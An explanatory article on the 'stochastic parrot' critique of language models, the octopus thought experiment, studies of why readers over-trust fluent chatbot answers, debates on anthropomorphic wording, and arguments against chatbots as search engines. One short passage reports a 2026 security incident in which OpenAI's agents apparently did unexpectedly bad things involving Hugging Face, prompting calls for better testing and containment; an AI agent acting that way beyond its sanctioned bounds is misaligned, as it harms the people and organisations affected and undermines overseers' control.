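# Bender, Gebru, Shah and the warning against trusting fluent language models

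## The scholars and their claim that language models lack meaning

Since 2020 a group of linguists, AI ethics researchers and information scientists has warned that people trust language models because the models write well, whether or not what they write is reliable. A language model learns to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Once trained, it can generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on models of this kind. The group's best-known name for such a model is "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper. The name reflects the group's claim that a system that learns only from text has no access to what the text means.

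Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote or co-wrote most of the central texts, the earliest of them with Alexander Koller of Saarland University. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in language technology, led Google's AI ethics research team when they worked with Bender on the 2021 paper. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Duran (2026) interviewed her in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* about what language models are and how their data centers affect the environment. Angelina McMillan-Major, another author of the 2021 paper, was then a doctoral student in linguistics at Washington. In 2022, Bender and Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the same university, wrote *Situating Search*, which extends the argument to search engines.

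Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models can be too big, and meaning is only part of their answer. They began with the energy and money that training consumes, and with the people harmed by climate change who gain little from ever larger English models, such as residents of the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100. They also objected that developers were collecting more web text than anyone could document, and that this text overrepresents some people. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, was trained on pages linked on Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American users were men. Models absorb and repeat the resulting biases. The paper also criticized laboratories for chasing scores on tests of language understanding without asking how the models reached them. Finally, it warned that readers may take synthetic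 text, which is generated by a machine, for the words of someone who stands behind it.

In late 2020, Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it, and she left that December. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper fell short of the company's standards and that Google had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its conduct and security rules. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

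### Bender and Koller's argument

The claim about meaning is older than the parrot. It grew out of a quarrel on Twitter in 2018, as the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, and Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave it its full form. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

Bender and Koller start by defining linguistic form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across to someone, and it concerns something outside language, such as the weather or a file that the speaker wants opened. Meaning is the relation between form and intent, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent. Understanding an utterance means getting from *e* to *i*. Between the two, Bender and Koller place the conventional meaning of an expression, which stays the same from one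 use to the next. A listener starts from this conventional meaning and works out the intent using what they know about the speaker and the situation.

A language model's training data contains expressions but not the intents behind them. It is like a bilingual dictionary with one column torn out. A learner could study the remaining column for years and become very good at predicting which entry tends to follow which, but could not learn the translations from it. So a system trained only to predict form cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Programming languages give a clearer example. If a system read all the Java code on the web but never saw a program run, it could not learn to execute one, because the data never included what the code computes.

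Their better-known illustration involves an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer most of what A sends. Then O cuts the cable and replies in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A reports building a coconut catapult, O can send the sort of praise B used to send, and A may be satisfied because A expects replies to make sense. Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to use them. Bender and Koller argue that the deception fails at this point, because O doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

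### The stochastic parrot

Bender and colleagues adopted this conclusion in 2021 and added to it. On pages 616 and 617 they describe human conversation, in which each party has something to convey, assumes some common ground and keeps a picture of the other's mind. They argue that a model's text rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine has no ability to do so. They conclude that any meaning a reader finds in the text comes from the reader. They therefore define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" refers to the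 probabilities and "parrot" to the repetition of forms.

This goes further than the 2020 argument, in which Bender and Koller reasoned from a definition of meaning to a limit on what a model can learn from text. A definition cannot settle whether a trained model contains some model of the world, because that depends on the model's internals. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the passage, suggests interpreting the sentence more narrowly, as a claim about what the generated text is grounded in and not about whatever else the surrounding system may contain.

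Bender and colleagues also relied on experiments in which models' scores fell sharply after researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, gave Google's model BERT a test in which it had to pick the premise that makes an argument work. It scored 77 percent, only a few points below people without training in logic. Much of that score came from words such as "not", which happened to appear more often in the right answers. When the researchers balanced the test so that such words appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, BERT did about as well as guessing. This was a serious finding about BERT, but it does not show how later models would perform.

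### Does meaning need more than text?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the theory that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to, which they take the octopus test to depend on. In their view, a concept's meaning comes from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this with *justice*, *prime number* and *quark*. People do not ground these concepts directly in perception either, and text is full of the relations that give such words their sense. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, nobody can infer from a model's training data or objective that it lacks meaning. One has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

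That is a stronger objection to a theory of reference than to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which concerns what a speaker is trying to communicate. An octopus with a perfect network of concepts might still have nothing to tell A. Some philosophers who explain meaning by relations among words also do not think those relations are enough. Inferentialism ties a word's meaning to the inferences it is used in, but according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), even this view has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

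Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, grant that reference matters but deny that each speaker needs contact with the thing referred to. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano never met him and know little about him. They still refer to him because they belong to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. The words in a model's training data have that kind of history too, so the octopus on the cable receives words that already refer. It is less clear whether the octopus belongs to the community or merely overhears it, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that the history may be enough for a model's words to refer.

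Experiments may be a better way than philosophical argument to decide whether language models lack meaning. Pavlick, in a 2023 paper that *Agentic Large Language Models* also summarizes, holds that researchers should look at whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. One such study, *Emergent World Representations* by Li and colleagues (2023), bears directly on the 2021 passage. They trained a small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. From the model's internal activity they could reconstruct which discs lay where, and when they altered that activity, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. The result shows that training a model to predict sequences can produce a model of what underlies them, though a board of 64 squares is a very small world and the result is not evidence about communicative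 intent. In a 2022 poll of researchers in language technology, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Current chatbots learn from more than raw text. Many train on images paired with words, and developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then use the ratings to adjust it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bender and Koller had allowed for this. When critics pointed out that Java code on the web includes tests, which list inputs and their expected outputs, Bender and Koller granted that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. It is less clear whether human ratings provide grounding, since they record what people liked and only indirectly what anyone meant. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the 2021 paper, has most trouble accepting its claim that language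 models write without any model of the reader's mind, because an industry now calibrates text to an imagined reader. Salvaggio is less impressed by live data, because a chatbot that can check whether a train has left is more useful but still receives the train's status as text.

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) still maintains that the models behind today's chatbots fundamentally only manipulate linguistic form.

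### Correct answers and reasoning

In Bender and Koller's octopus story, A's plea for help against a bear was meant to be the hard case. In an appendix, they gave the plea to GPT-2, which produced useless advice. Present-day chatbots handle such requests easily, so the story has failed as a forecast of what a language model could not do. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) offers a fallback, that models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". But any new success can then count as proof that form was enough for that task, so the claim doesn't rule anything out.

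Other statements do rule out some explanations for a model's correct answers. Shah and Bender wrote in *Situating Search* that "no reasoning is involved" when a model answers correctly. In a 2024 lecture, Bender called correct output "just by chance" and likened a model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*.

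In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem shows that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against formal rules, certified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

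Nobody had a proof for the model to copy, and long valid arguments don't arise by chance. If reasoning means using sound steps to reach a conclusion no one had established, then the system reasoned, and the 2022 sentence is false as a general statement. Bender could reserve the word for a process like the one in human heads, but she would then need evidence about the mechanisms in both humans and models. In the encyclopedia article, she instead objects that claims of reasoning extrapolate from finite sets of test questions, and that the testers may be reading "reasoning" into a system that models the distribution of words. This is a fair worry about test scores, since training data can contain the questions or similar ones, but it has much less force against a new theorem.

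The proof shows less about meaning. Lean accepts or rejects strings of symbols by fixed rules, without connecting them to quantum computers or anything else. A system might find a valid derivation in a similar way, without intending to communicate anything, so the proof doesn't help settle whether the system grasps meaning as Bender and Koller define it. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, the proof is good evidence of meaning, because a system that handles concepts correctly throughout a long and original argument has captured a large part of the role those concepts play.

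### The 2026 clarifications

Bender and Mitchell both answered their critics on Medium in 2026, Bender in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and Mitchell in *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" only to language models, not to whole AI systems, which may combine a model with search tools, calculators or proof checkers. This is consistent with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings. Salvaggio makes a similar distinction in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, where he steps back from using the parrot to describe systems that act through several cooperating agents. The phrase therefore doesn't apply to much of present-day AI. But this doesn't explain away the theorem, because a language model still has to supply ideas worth checking, even if other software organizes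 the attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones.

Mitchell also defends the phrase as a name for the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay that calls the parrot argument refuted on some readings and valid on others, doubts that the original argument implied this. People do make this mistake, but the case that language models can reason now rests on results that others can check and depends little on fluency.

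Bender replies that "stochastic parrot" was a description and never a testable hypothesis, but descriptions can still be wrong. "Haphazardly" is a poor description of a system that produces a correct new proof, and researchers can test whether a system lacks any model of the world, as they did in the Othello study. Bender also grants that models trained on images and text have a thin kind of understanding. This is consistent with the 2020 argument, since such a model can link the word "cat" to pictures of cats, which lie outside language. But many leading chatbots are now trained on images, so the exception covers much of what people use.

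Together, the replies narrow the claim more than they answer the objections. They give no good reason to keep the statement "No reasoning is involved", and they don't settle the philosophical dispute over text and reference. The denial of communicative intent withstands the objections better, because neither a valid proof nor a link between words and pictures shows that a model is trying to tell its reader something. Whether the model's answers are reliable is a separate question that the definition of meaning doesn't address.

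## Why readers trust fluent text

A chatbot's answer looks like something a competent person might have typed, and many readers have little else to judge it by. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that readers respond to such text as though a person had meant it. The text had recently improved sharply. Earlier models typically based each word on the previous five or fewer, so they could not stay on a subject for long. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could do so for paragraphs. When researchers gave it a prompt about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, it produced a biography of the group's leader with dates, postings and the name of a special forces unit. In a newspaper, such details would suggest that a reporter had looked them up.

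### Coherence in the eye of the beholder

The argument in section 6 of the 2021 paper starts from ordinary conversation, where a listener judges from the speaker and the situation whether "It's cold in here" is a complaint or a request to shut the window. People do the same with authors they have never met. Someone who finds a note on a windshield forms a rough idea of who left it and why, and uses that idea to interpret the words.

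Readers look for an intention that would explain the words in any text in a language they know, including synthetic text. When they find one that fits, they experience the text as coherent. Bender and colleagues therefore write that "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder". In her 2026 encyclopedia article, Bender explains that people have to "imagine a mind behind the text" to make sense of language. Readers can be somewhat wrong about a human author and still understand the text reasonably well, but she argues that with synthetic text they imagine a mind that isn't there.

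Readers also assume that a person or organization is responsible for what a text says. A pharmacist who writes out a dose has a reason to check it, because they will have to explain any mistake. Synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone taking responsibility for it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) adds that accountability matters for meaning as well as truth, since the same words can mean different things from different speakers.

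This argument has a gap, because people can interpret a text without believing it. They work out what advertisers and liars intend, and often discount what they hear. The habit of imagining a speaker explains why synthetic text makes sense to readers, but something else must explain over-trust, which means relying on an output more than its reliability warrants. Readers may over-trust synthetic text because they assume someone is accountable for it, or because they habitually treat polished writing as a sign of knowledge. Bender and her co-authors drew on research into human conversation and reported no experiment on readers of synthetic text.

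### The "good morning" translation

In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. The original post had an author who meant something by it. The police took the translated phrase as a guide to what he meant and held him responsible for it. But he had not written that phrase, and neither had anyone else who could explain or correct it. A reader who doesn't know Arabic, or never looks at the original, can't notice the mistranslation.

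Fluency probably mattered little here, because a two-word phrase has few chances to sound odd. Bender and colleagues expected longer passages to be more deceptive, since coherent text may hide the clues to an error. They cited *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), which tested how bad machine translations change readers' trust.

Martindale and Carpuat recruited American adults online and analyzed 89 responses. Everyone read five translated news passages, rated their trust in each translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and reported whether their trust had changed. Only the fourth passage differed between the groups: 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw one in broken English that kept more of the meaning, and 28 saw one that read well but misled them. Readers reacted strongly to the broken English and much less to the misleading version. The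 researchers had expected the misleading translation to damage trust most, because its readers would discover that they had believed something false.

This was a pilot study with one bad passage of each kind, and the groups differed from the start. Of those who saw the misleading translation, 57 percent already had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31 percent of those who saw the broken English. Readers of the broken English also had some reason for their distrust, since it was so hard to follow that half of those who had understood every other passage got its comprehension question wrong.

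### Accuracy, length and stated confidence

Chatbots now rarely write broken English, so fluency no longer helps readers much in telling good answers from bad ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, using only the model's wording and their own knowledge. Each person judged answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, given by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all older models.

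The main measure is how often a reader gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 to 60 percent, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 75 to 78 percent. Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the text.

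Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right, and participants had no way of knowing that. The choice of questions does less to explain why readers had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

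A more recent experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), found the same weakness. People judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine that came with various indicators of confidence. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. They also thought the incorrect answers gave them nearly as much information for judging accuracy as the correct ones (3.38 against 3.45).

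Steyvers and colleagues then varied length and stated confidence separately with the other 179 participants. Explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' estimates rose with each step. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) also produced more confidence than short ones (24 to 34 words), which produced more than a bare statement of how sure the model was. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence can be a useful cue if it matches the model's actual chance of being right. In a simulation that matched the wording to the model's internal probability, readers' estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

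These two experiments show that people have trouble spotting errors in well-written text and that extra length gives readers unwarranted confidence. Neither compared fluent answers with clumsy ones, so the direct evidence that fluency itself produces trust still comes mostly from the small translation study.

### The Eliza effect and human-like design

Bender traces the problem to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions. If a user typed "You hate me", a rule swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to give "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum assumed that nobody who saw the rules would credit the program with understanding. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists proposed using it to widen access to therapy. Bender defines the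 "Eliza effect" as the tendency to attribute understanding or thought to computer systems that produce fluent, flexible language.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* summarizes research in which people used the same social cues with computers as with other people, even though they knew they were dealing with software. The anecdotes about ELIZA show that users confided in a program, but they don't show that people would accept a program's medical advice, because ELIZA gave its users almost no facts to believe.

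Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested whether a more human manner increases trust. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that may lack them. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On rating scales, 75 percent of participants placed the chatbot toward the "conscious" end. But when participants described in their own words what had seemed human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. Their descriptions focused on the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot took their point of view, and how fast it replied. So the scales may overstate how many people see the chatbot as conscious.

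The second study involved 2,400 people in six countries, all of whom knew they were talking to a language model. The most human-like version had a name, used casual language, varied its reply times and showed warmth. The least human-like version was neutral and kept to the task. People rated the most human-like version about 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness, but not significantly more intelligent or competent. The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a game played for real money, and found no general increase. Features that raised trust in some countries could lower it in others. The conversations covered harmless topics, so the study did not test whether people would accept a false answer.

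*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a smaller experiment, also measured trust separately from other impressions. It tested chatbots that talked to people about a charitable cause, giving them eight personalities by varying their attitude, authority and reasoning style. Personality had a medium-sized effect on how competent people thought the chatbot was. Differences in trust fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06), which is weak evidence either way. People trusted pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points less than optimistic ones, while authority and reasoning style made no difference to trust.

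### Whom the scholars blame

If people imagine a speaker by reflex, blaming them for being gullible makes little sense. Bender criticizes the companies that profit from the reflex. In their 2026 op-ed *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, point to the chat format, the use of "I" and "me", and marketing that speaks of "reasoning" and "intelligence". They also fault the press for adopting the companies' vocabulary. In November 2025, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter to which Bender contributes, accused OpenAI of trying to shift the blame for its chatbot's bad legal and medical advice onto users.

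Bender also criticizes people in authority who hand their decisions to machines. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that if awarding a tender is purely mechanical, the government can automate it, but if it requires judgment, as she thinks far more likely, elected officials are avoiding a duty that voters gave them. She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who explained in 1996 why responsibility becomes hard to trace in computer systems. Many people contribute to a system, its license denies liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer itself is the easiest thing to blame.

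The criticism of companies has weaker support, because experiments on human-like design do not show that companies can reliably raise trust by giving a chatbot a name and a friendly tone. The criticism of officials doesn't depend on how human Diella seems, since a minister who signs whatever a spreadsheet recommends avoids responsibility in the same way.

### Advice on wording

Bender and Inie want writers to stop describing software as if it were a person. They follow the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" may be fooled by the label, and suggested calling it "G0034" instead. In June 2026 they offered replacements in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation", a chatbot becomes a "conversation simulator", and a model is "good for"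 a task instead of "good at" it. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". They admit that some of these phrases are clunky and longer than the originals.

The op-ed says that human-like descriptions promote misplaced trust, but experiments give this little support. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions, one with human-like wording and one without. Of the 815 people in the study, 718 read one of these versions and answered questions about AI before and after. The researchers combined the results for both technologies and compared the two wordings on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors. The evidence favored little or no difference on 12 and was inconclusive on the other.

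The remaining 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative. A single reading session can change opinions, but the content seemed to matter more than the style. Hou and colleagues did not test whether people would believe a chatbot's answers, and years of exposure might have effects that one session doesn't. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Inie, Bender and two co-authors, which found no overall effect of such wording on trust.

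One objection to the advice is that human-like language is useful shorthand. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in another city without believing that phones have thoughts. Bender and Inie accept that metaphors are helpful shortcuts but warn that they give a false sense of understanding. The phone example works because everyone knows not to take it literally. With language models, people disagree about whether "reasons" or "understands" is literally true, so a listener can't tell how literally to take these words. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, quoted in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), call one way of exploiting this uncertainty "glosslighting". A speaker uses a familiar word for its human associations and, when challenged, retreats to a narrow technical definition.

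Word choice can change how readers understand an event, as a dispute in August 2026 shows. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as the rise and fall of secret AI "civilizations". Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers need much better testing and containment, but he objected to Patel's language.

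Some of the replacements are more informative than others. "The students used ChatGPT" is as short as the original and makes clear who acted. "Undesirable output", the suggested substitute for "hallucination", is less informative because it covers rude answers as well as false ones. "False output" would be better. The proposed replacement for "AI agent" is "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", chosen partly for its unpleasant acronym. This phrase adds a judgment of its own and would be wrong for a system whose work a proof checker has verified.

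### If language models did understand

If language models do understand what they write, readers who look for an intention might sometimes find a real one, and the coherence would not be only the readers' own work. That would undermine the 2021 paper's claim that comprehension is an illusion when one side of a conversation has no meaning to convey. Understanding would not make the answers reliable, however, since people who understand their subject can still be careless or dishonest. Even if GPT-4o had understood the questions in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers would have been no better at spotting wrong answers.

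People rightly rely on pocket calculators, which understand nothing, because calculators are accurate and manufacturers stand behind them. Bender and colleagues allow for something similar in a footnote, which suggests asking whether a system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A railway that refunds passengers who miss a train because of its chatbot's answer has accepted some of that accountability, whether or not the chatbot understands the answer.

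## Why the critics reject chatbots as search engines

Bender and Shah would not want a chatbot to replace a search engine even if readers had good reason to trust it because its answers were accurate and its owner took responsibility for them. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) argue that people searching for information need more than an answer, because they also use the search to work out what to ask, which sources exist and whom to believe.

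### Google's plans for search

Shah and Bender were responding to plans from Google researchers in 2021. A conventional search engine indexes the words on each page, retrieves pages that match a query and ranks them. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) thought that choosing among ranked results put a "rather significant cognitive burden" on users. They proposed replacing the index with a single language model trained on the pages themselves. The model would write one answer from many documents and cite evidence for its statements, as a good Wikipedia article does. They wanted the answers to be as good as a human expert's, whether or not the model understood them. They admitted that the models of the time made things up and could not identify the source documents for their statements. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, illustrated the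 idea with a model that got the university's founding year wrong.

*Rethinking Search* proposed research, not a product. In the same year, however, Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model for conversation, and announced MUM, a system meant to save people from entering several queries for one task. Google's example was a hiker who has climbed Mount Adams and asks how to prepare for Mount Fuji. Shah and Bender discuss all three together, though they note that Google had given few details.

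Shah and Bender's technical objection is that nothing in a language model's design handles arithmetic or reasoning about time. This depends on their claim that models produce correct answers without reasoning, which is hard to maintain now that a system built on a language model has found a new mathematical proof. They consider their conceptual objection more important. They called the idea of getting expert answers from a machine "a technologist's dream", and argued that Google's researchers had misunderstood why people search and had cited no evidence that anyone was asking for such answers.

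That last remark has not held up. Melumad observes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that millions of people have started using language models to get knowledge since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. But their popularity doesn't settle the conceptual objection, because people can like a tool and still lose something by using it.

### Sixteen ways of looking for information

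Shah and Bender borrow a framework for describing what people do when they search, which the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four dimensions with two options each.

| Dimension | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Searching for something known | Scanning a collection |
| Goal | Selecting an item | Learning about what there is |
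| Retrieval | Specifying the item in advance | Recognizing it on sight |
| Resource | The information itself | Information about it, such as who published it |

Each of the four dimensions has two options, which combine to give 16 "information seeking strategies". People switch between these strategies during a single task. For example, someone buying a mattress may not know what one should cost or which features matter. They scan what is on sale, find out what they care about, and only then look for a particular kind. If they ask a chatbot "What is the best mattress?", they get an answer before they have any criteria of their own. Shah and Bender complain that Google's proposals made no allowance for such changes of strategy.

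The framework organizes their argument but doesn't prove it. Shah and Bender matched the strategies with a list of 20 intentions people have when they use a search engine, such as finding a known page or checking whether something is correct. By their reading, which they call subjective, all 20 fall under five of the 16 strategies. They then reasoned about how a chatbot would handle each of the five, without testing any chatbots.

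### The advice nurse and the eviction

One of their examples is a person in the United States who asks, "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" This person doesn't know that the answer depends on their hospital or insurance plan.

A librarian who has handled such questions before would know that the right phone number depends on the person's insurance, and would ask about it before looking anything up. A search engine would return pages from different hospitals and insurers, with their names in the results and web addresses, so the person would have at least a chance of noticing that the choice matters. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to do worst, probably producing something that looked like a phone number but might not be real, and failing to mention which patients could call it. Hospital websites tell readers that "you" can call at any hour, and only the context shows that "you"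 means the hospital's own patients.

The critics thought a chatbot could match the librarian in their example only with "science-fiction level advances in technology". Chatbots can now ask which insurer someone has, search the web and link to the insurer's page. The example still shows why a good answer may have to begin with a question.

The eviction example has lasted better. A tenant asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A chatbot might blend text from any of these and link to one or two. The tenant could get a usable answer without learning that other kinds of help exist, or that some organizations offering help are dangerous. A list of links doesn't label the predatory companies either, but it shows the tenant several names to compare. A chatbot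 could do the same if it listed the organizations and said who runs each. The example is therefore an objection to blended answers from any kind of system.

Shah and Bender draw three criticisms of chatbots as search tools from such cases. The first is that answers carry too much authority, because a direct answer suggests that the matter is closed, while a link suggests somewhere to look further. In 2021 Google responded to the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with "Kannada", the language of around 40 million people. To answer the question directly is to accept the false assumption that some language is the ugliest. The second criticism is that combining sources hides how many there are and how much they differ. The third is that false answers mislead people in ways they have trouble recovering from.

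The critics concede that a chatbot may suit simple lookups, such as the height of Mount Fuji, but not when the subject is sensitive. Someone who takes the painkiller OxyContin and asks how many drinks they can have that night is asking for a single fact, but a confident wrong answer could harm them.

### A chatbot that is always right

Shah and Bender developed the argument in *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), after ChatGPT had become popular. They compare ways of getting information by how much control people keep. People who go straight to a website see where the information comes from. When they use a search engine, they give up some control because they don't know why it ranked the results as it did, but they can still question the results and look for alternatives. They can do much less of this with a single generated answer. Shah and Bender therefore defend some "friction",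 meaning small efforts that give people a chance to question what they find and change what they are asking.

The critics' examples show how much can depend on context. In October 2021 a Twitter user posted Google's summary of a medical page about seizures. The page listed things not to do when someone has had a seizure, but Google dropped the words "Do not" when it extracted the list, which turned the warnings into instructions. In May 2024, *Information is Relational* (Bender, 2024) collected similar errors from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. One included the claim that Mount Rainier was unlikely to erupt in most people's lifetimes, except possibly at the very end. This was a joke from a satirical Seattle newspaper, and anyone reading it there would have recognized it as one.

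Bender argues that better technology would not solve the problem, even if it eliminated wrong answers like these. Suppose someone enters a medical question into a search engine and gets links to the Mayo Clinic, the commercial site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a forum for people with the same condition. They may know that the Mayo Clinic is a renowned hospital and that WebMD has doctors check its articles. They may also share Bender's view that Dr. Oz is a charlatan. Forum posts need checking, but the forum also connects them with people going through the same illness. If a chatbot instead reproduces information from all four, even accurately, the person no longer sees who said what and may never find out that the forum exists. If they always search this way, they also stop learning which sources deserve trust.

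Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, concludes that even a chatbot that reliably got the right answer would be "a terrible technology for information access", because it would cut off sense-making. Sense-making includes refining a question and seeing how different sources relate to it and to each other. She considers it essential to information literacy, the ability to find, compare and judge sources.

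Some people miss seeing sources when they use a chatbot. In interviews for *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, a study of health information, one participant said that "at least with Google, I can verify the source". Another was unsure where a chatbot's information came from but knew what they were getting from the Mayo Clinic.

Bender's argument is strongest for questions that have no single correct answer. A patient choosing between two reasonable treatments needs to know who recommends each and why, as well as accurate facts. But sense-making adds little to a correct answer about the highest safe dose of a drug, and getting that answer directly saves time. People who never look at sources may become worse at judging them, though if they had a chatbot that was always right, they would need that skill less often, mainly for matters of judgment and for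 deciding whether to believe the chatbot.

### Users who only want an answer

When Bender made this argument on social media in November 2024, many people replied that newer systems look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software runs a web search and a language model summarizes the pages it finds, usually with links. Bender argued that this doesn't help because the summary may contain errors or leave out something important, and omissions are hard to notice. She said the summary also discourages people from opening the links and still presents every question as having an answer that the computer can supply.

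How often summaries are wrong and how often people open the links are empirical questions. Bender's third reason is the weakest, because a chatbot can describe each side of a disagreement among experts. Shah and Bender answered this objection in advance in 2022. They argued that people who learn that several views exist still don't know how widely each is held or what kind of source supports it. That is true, but a page of links doesn't provide that information either, and Shah and Bender admit that ordinary search engines show misinformation alongside credible sources.

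Some people told Bender that they often used chatbots for search and were happy with them. She replied that she was sorry to hear it and asked them to reconsider, partly because of the systems' environmental and social effects. Her reply doesn't show that they were wrong about what they needed. Someone with a burst pipe needs to know which valve to close and has little time to compare plumbers' websites. Shah and Bender's own 2024 paper cites a survey of more than 1,300 online workers in which 61 percent could not imagine a search engine that gave up speed for quality.

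*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared people who made decisions using a language model with people who used traditional search. Those who used the language model finished faster, entered fewer queries and found the experience more satisfying. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

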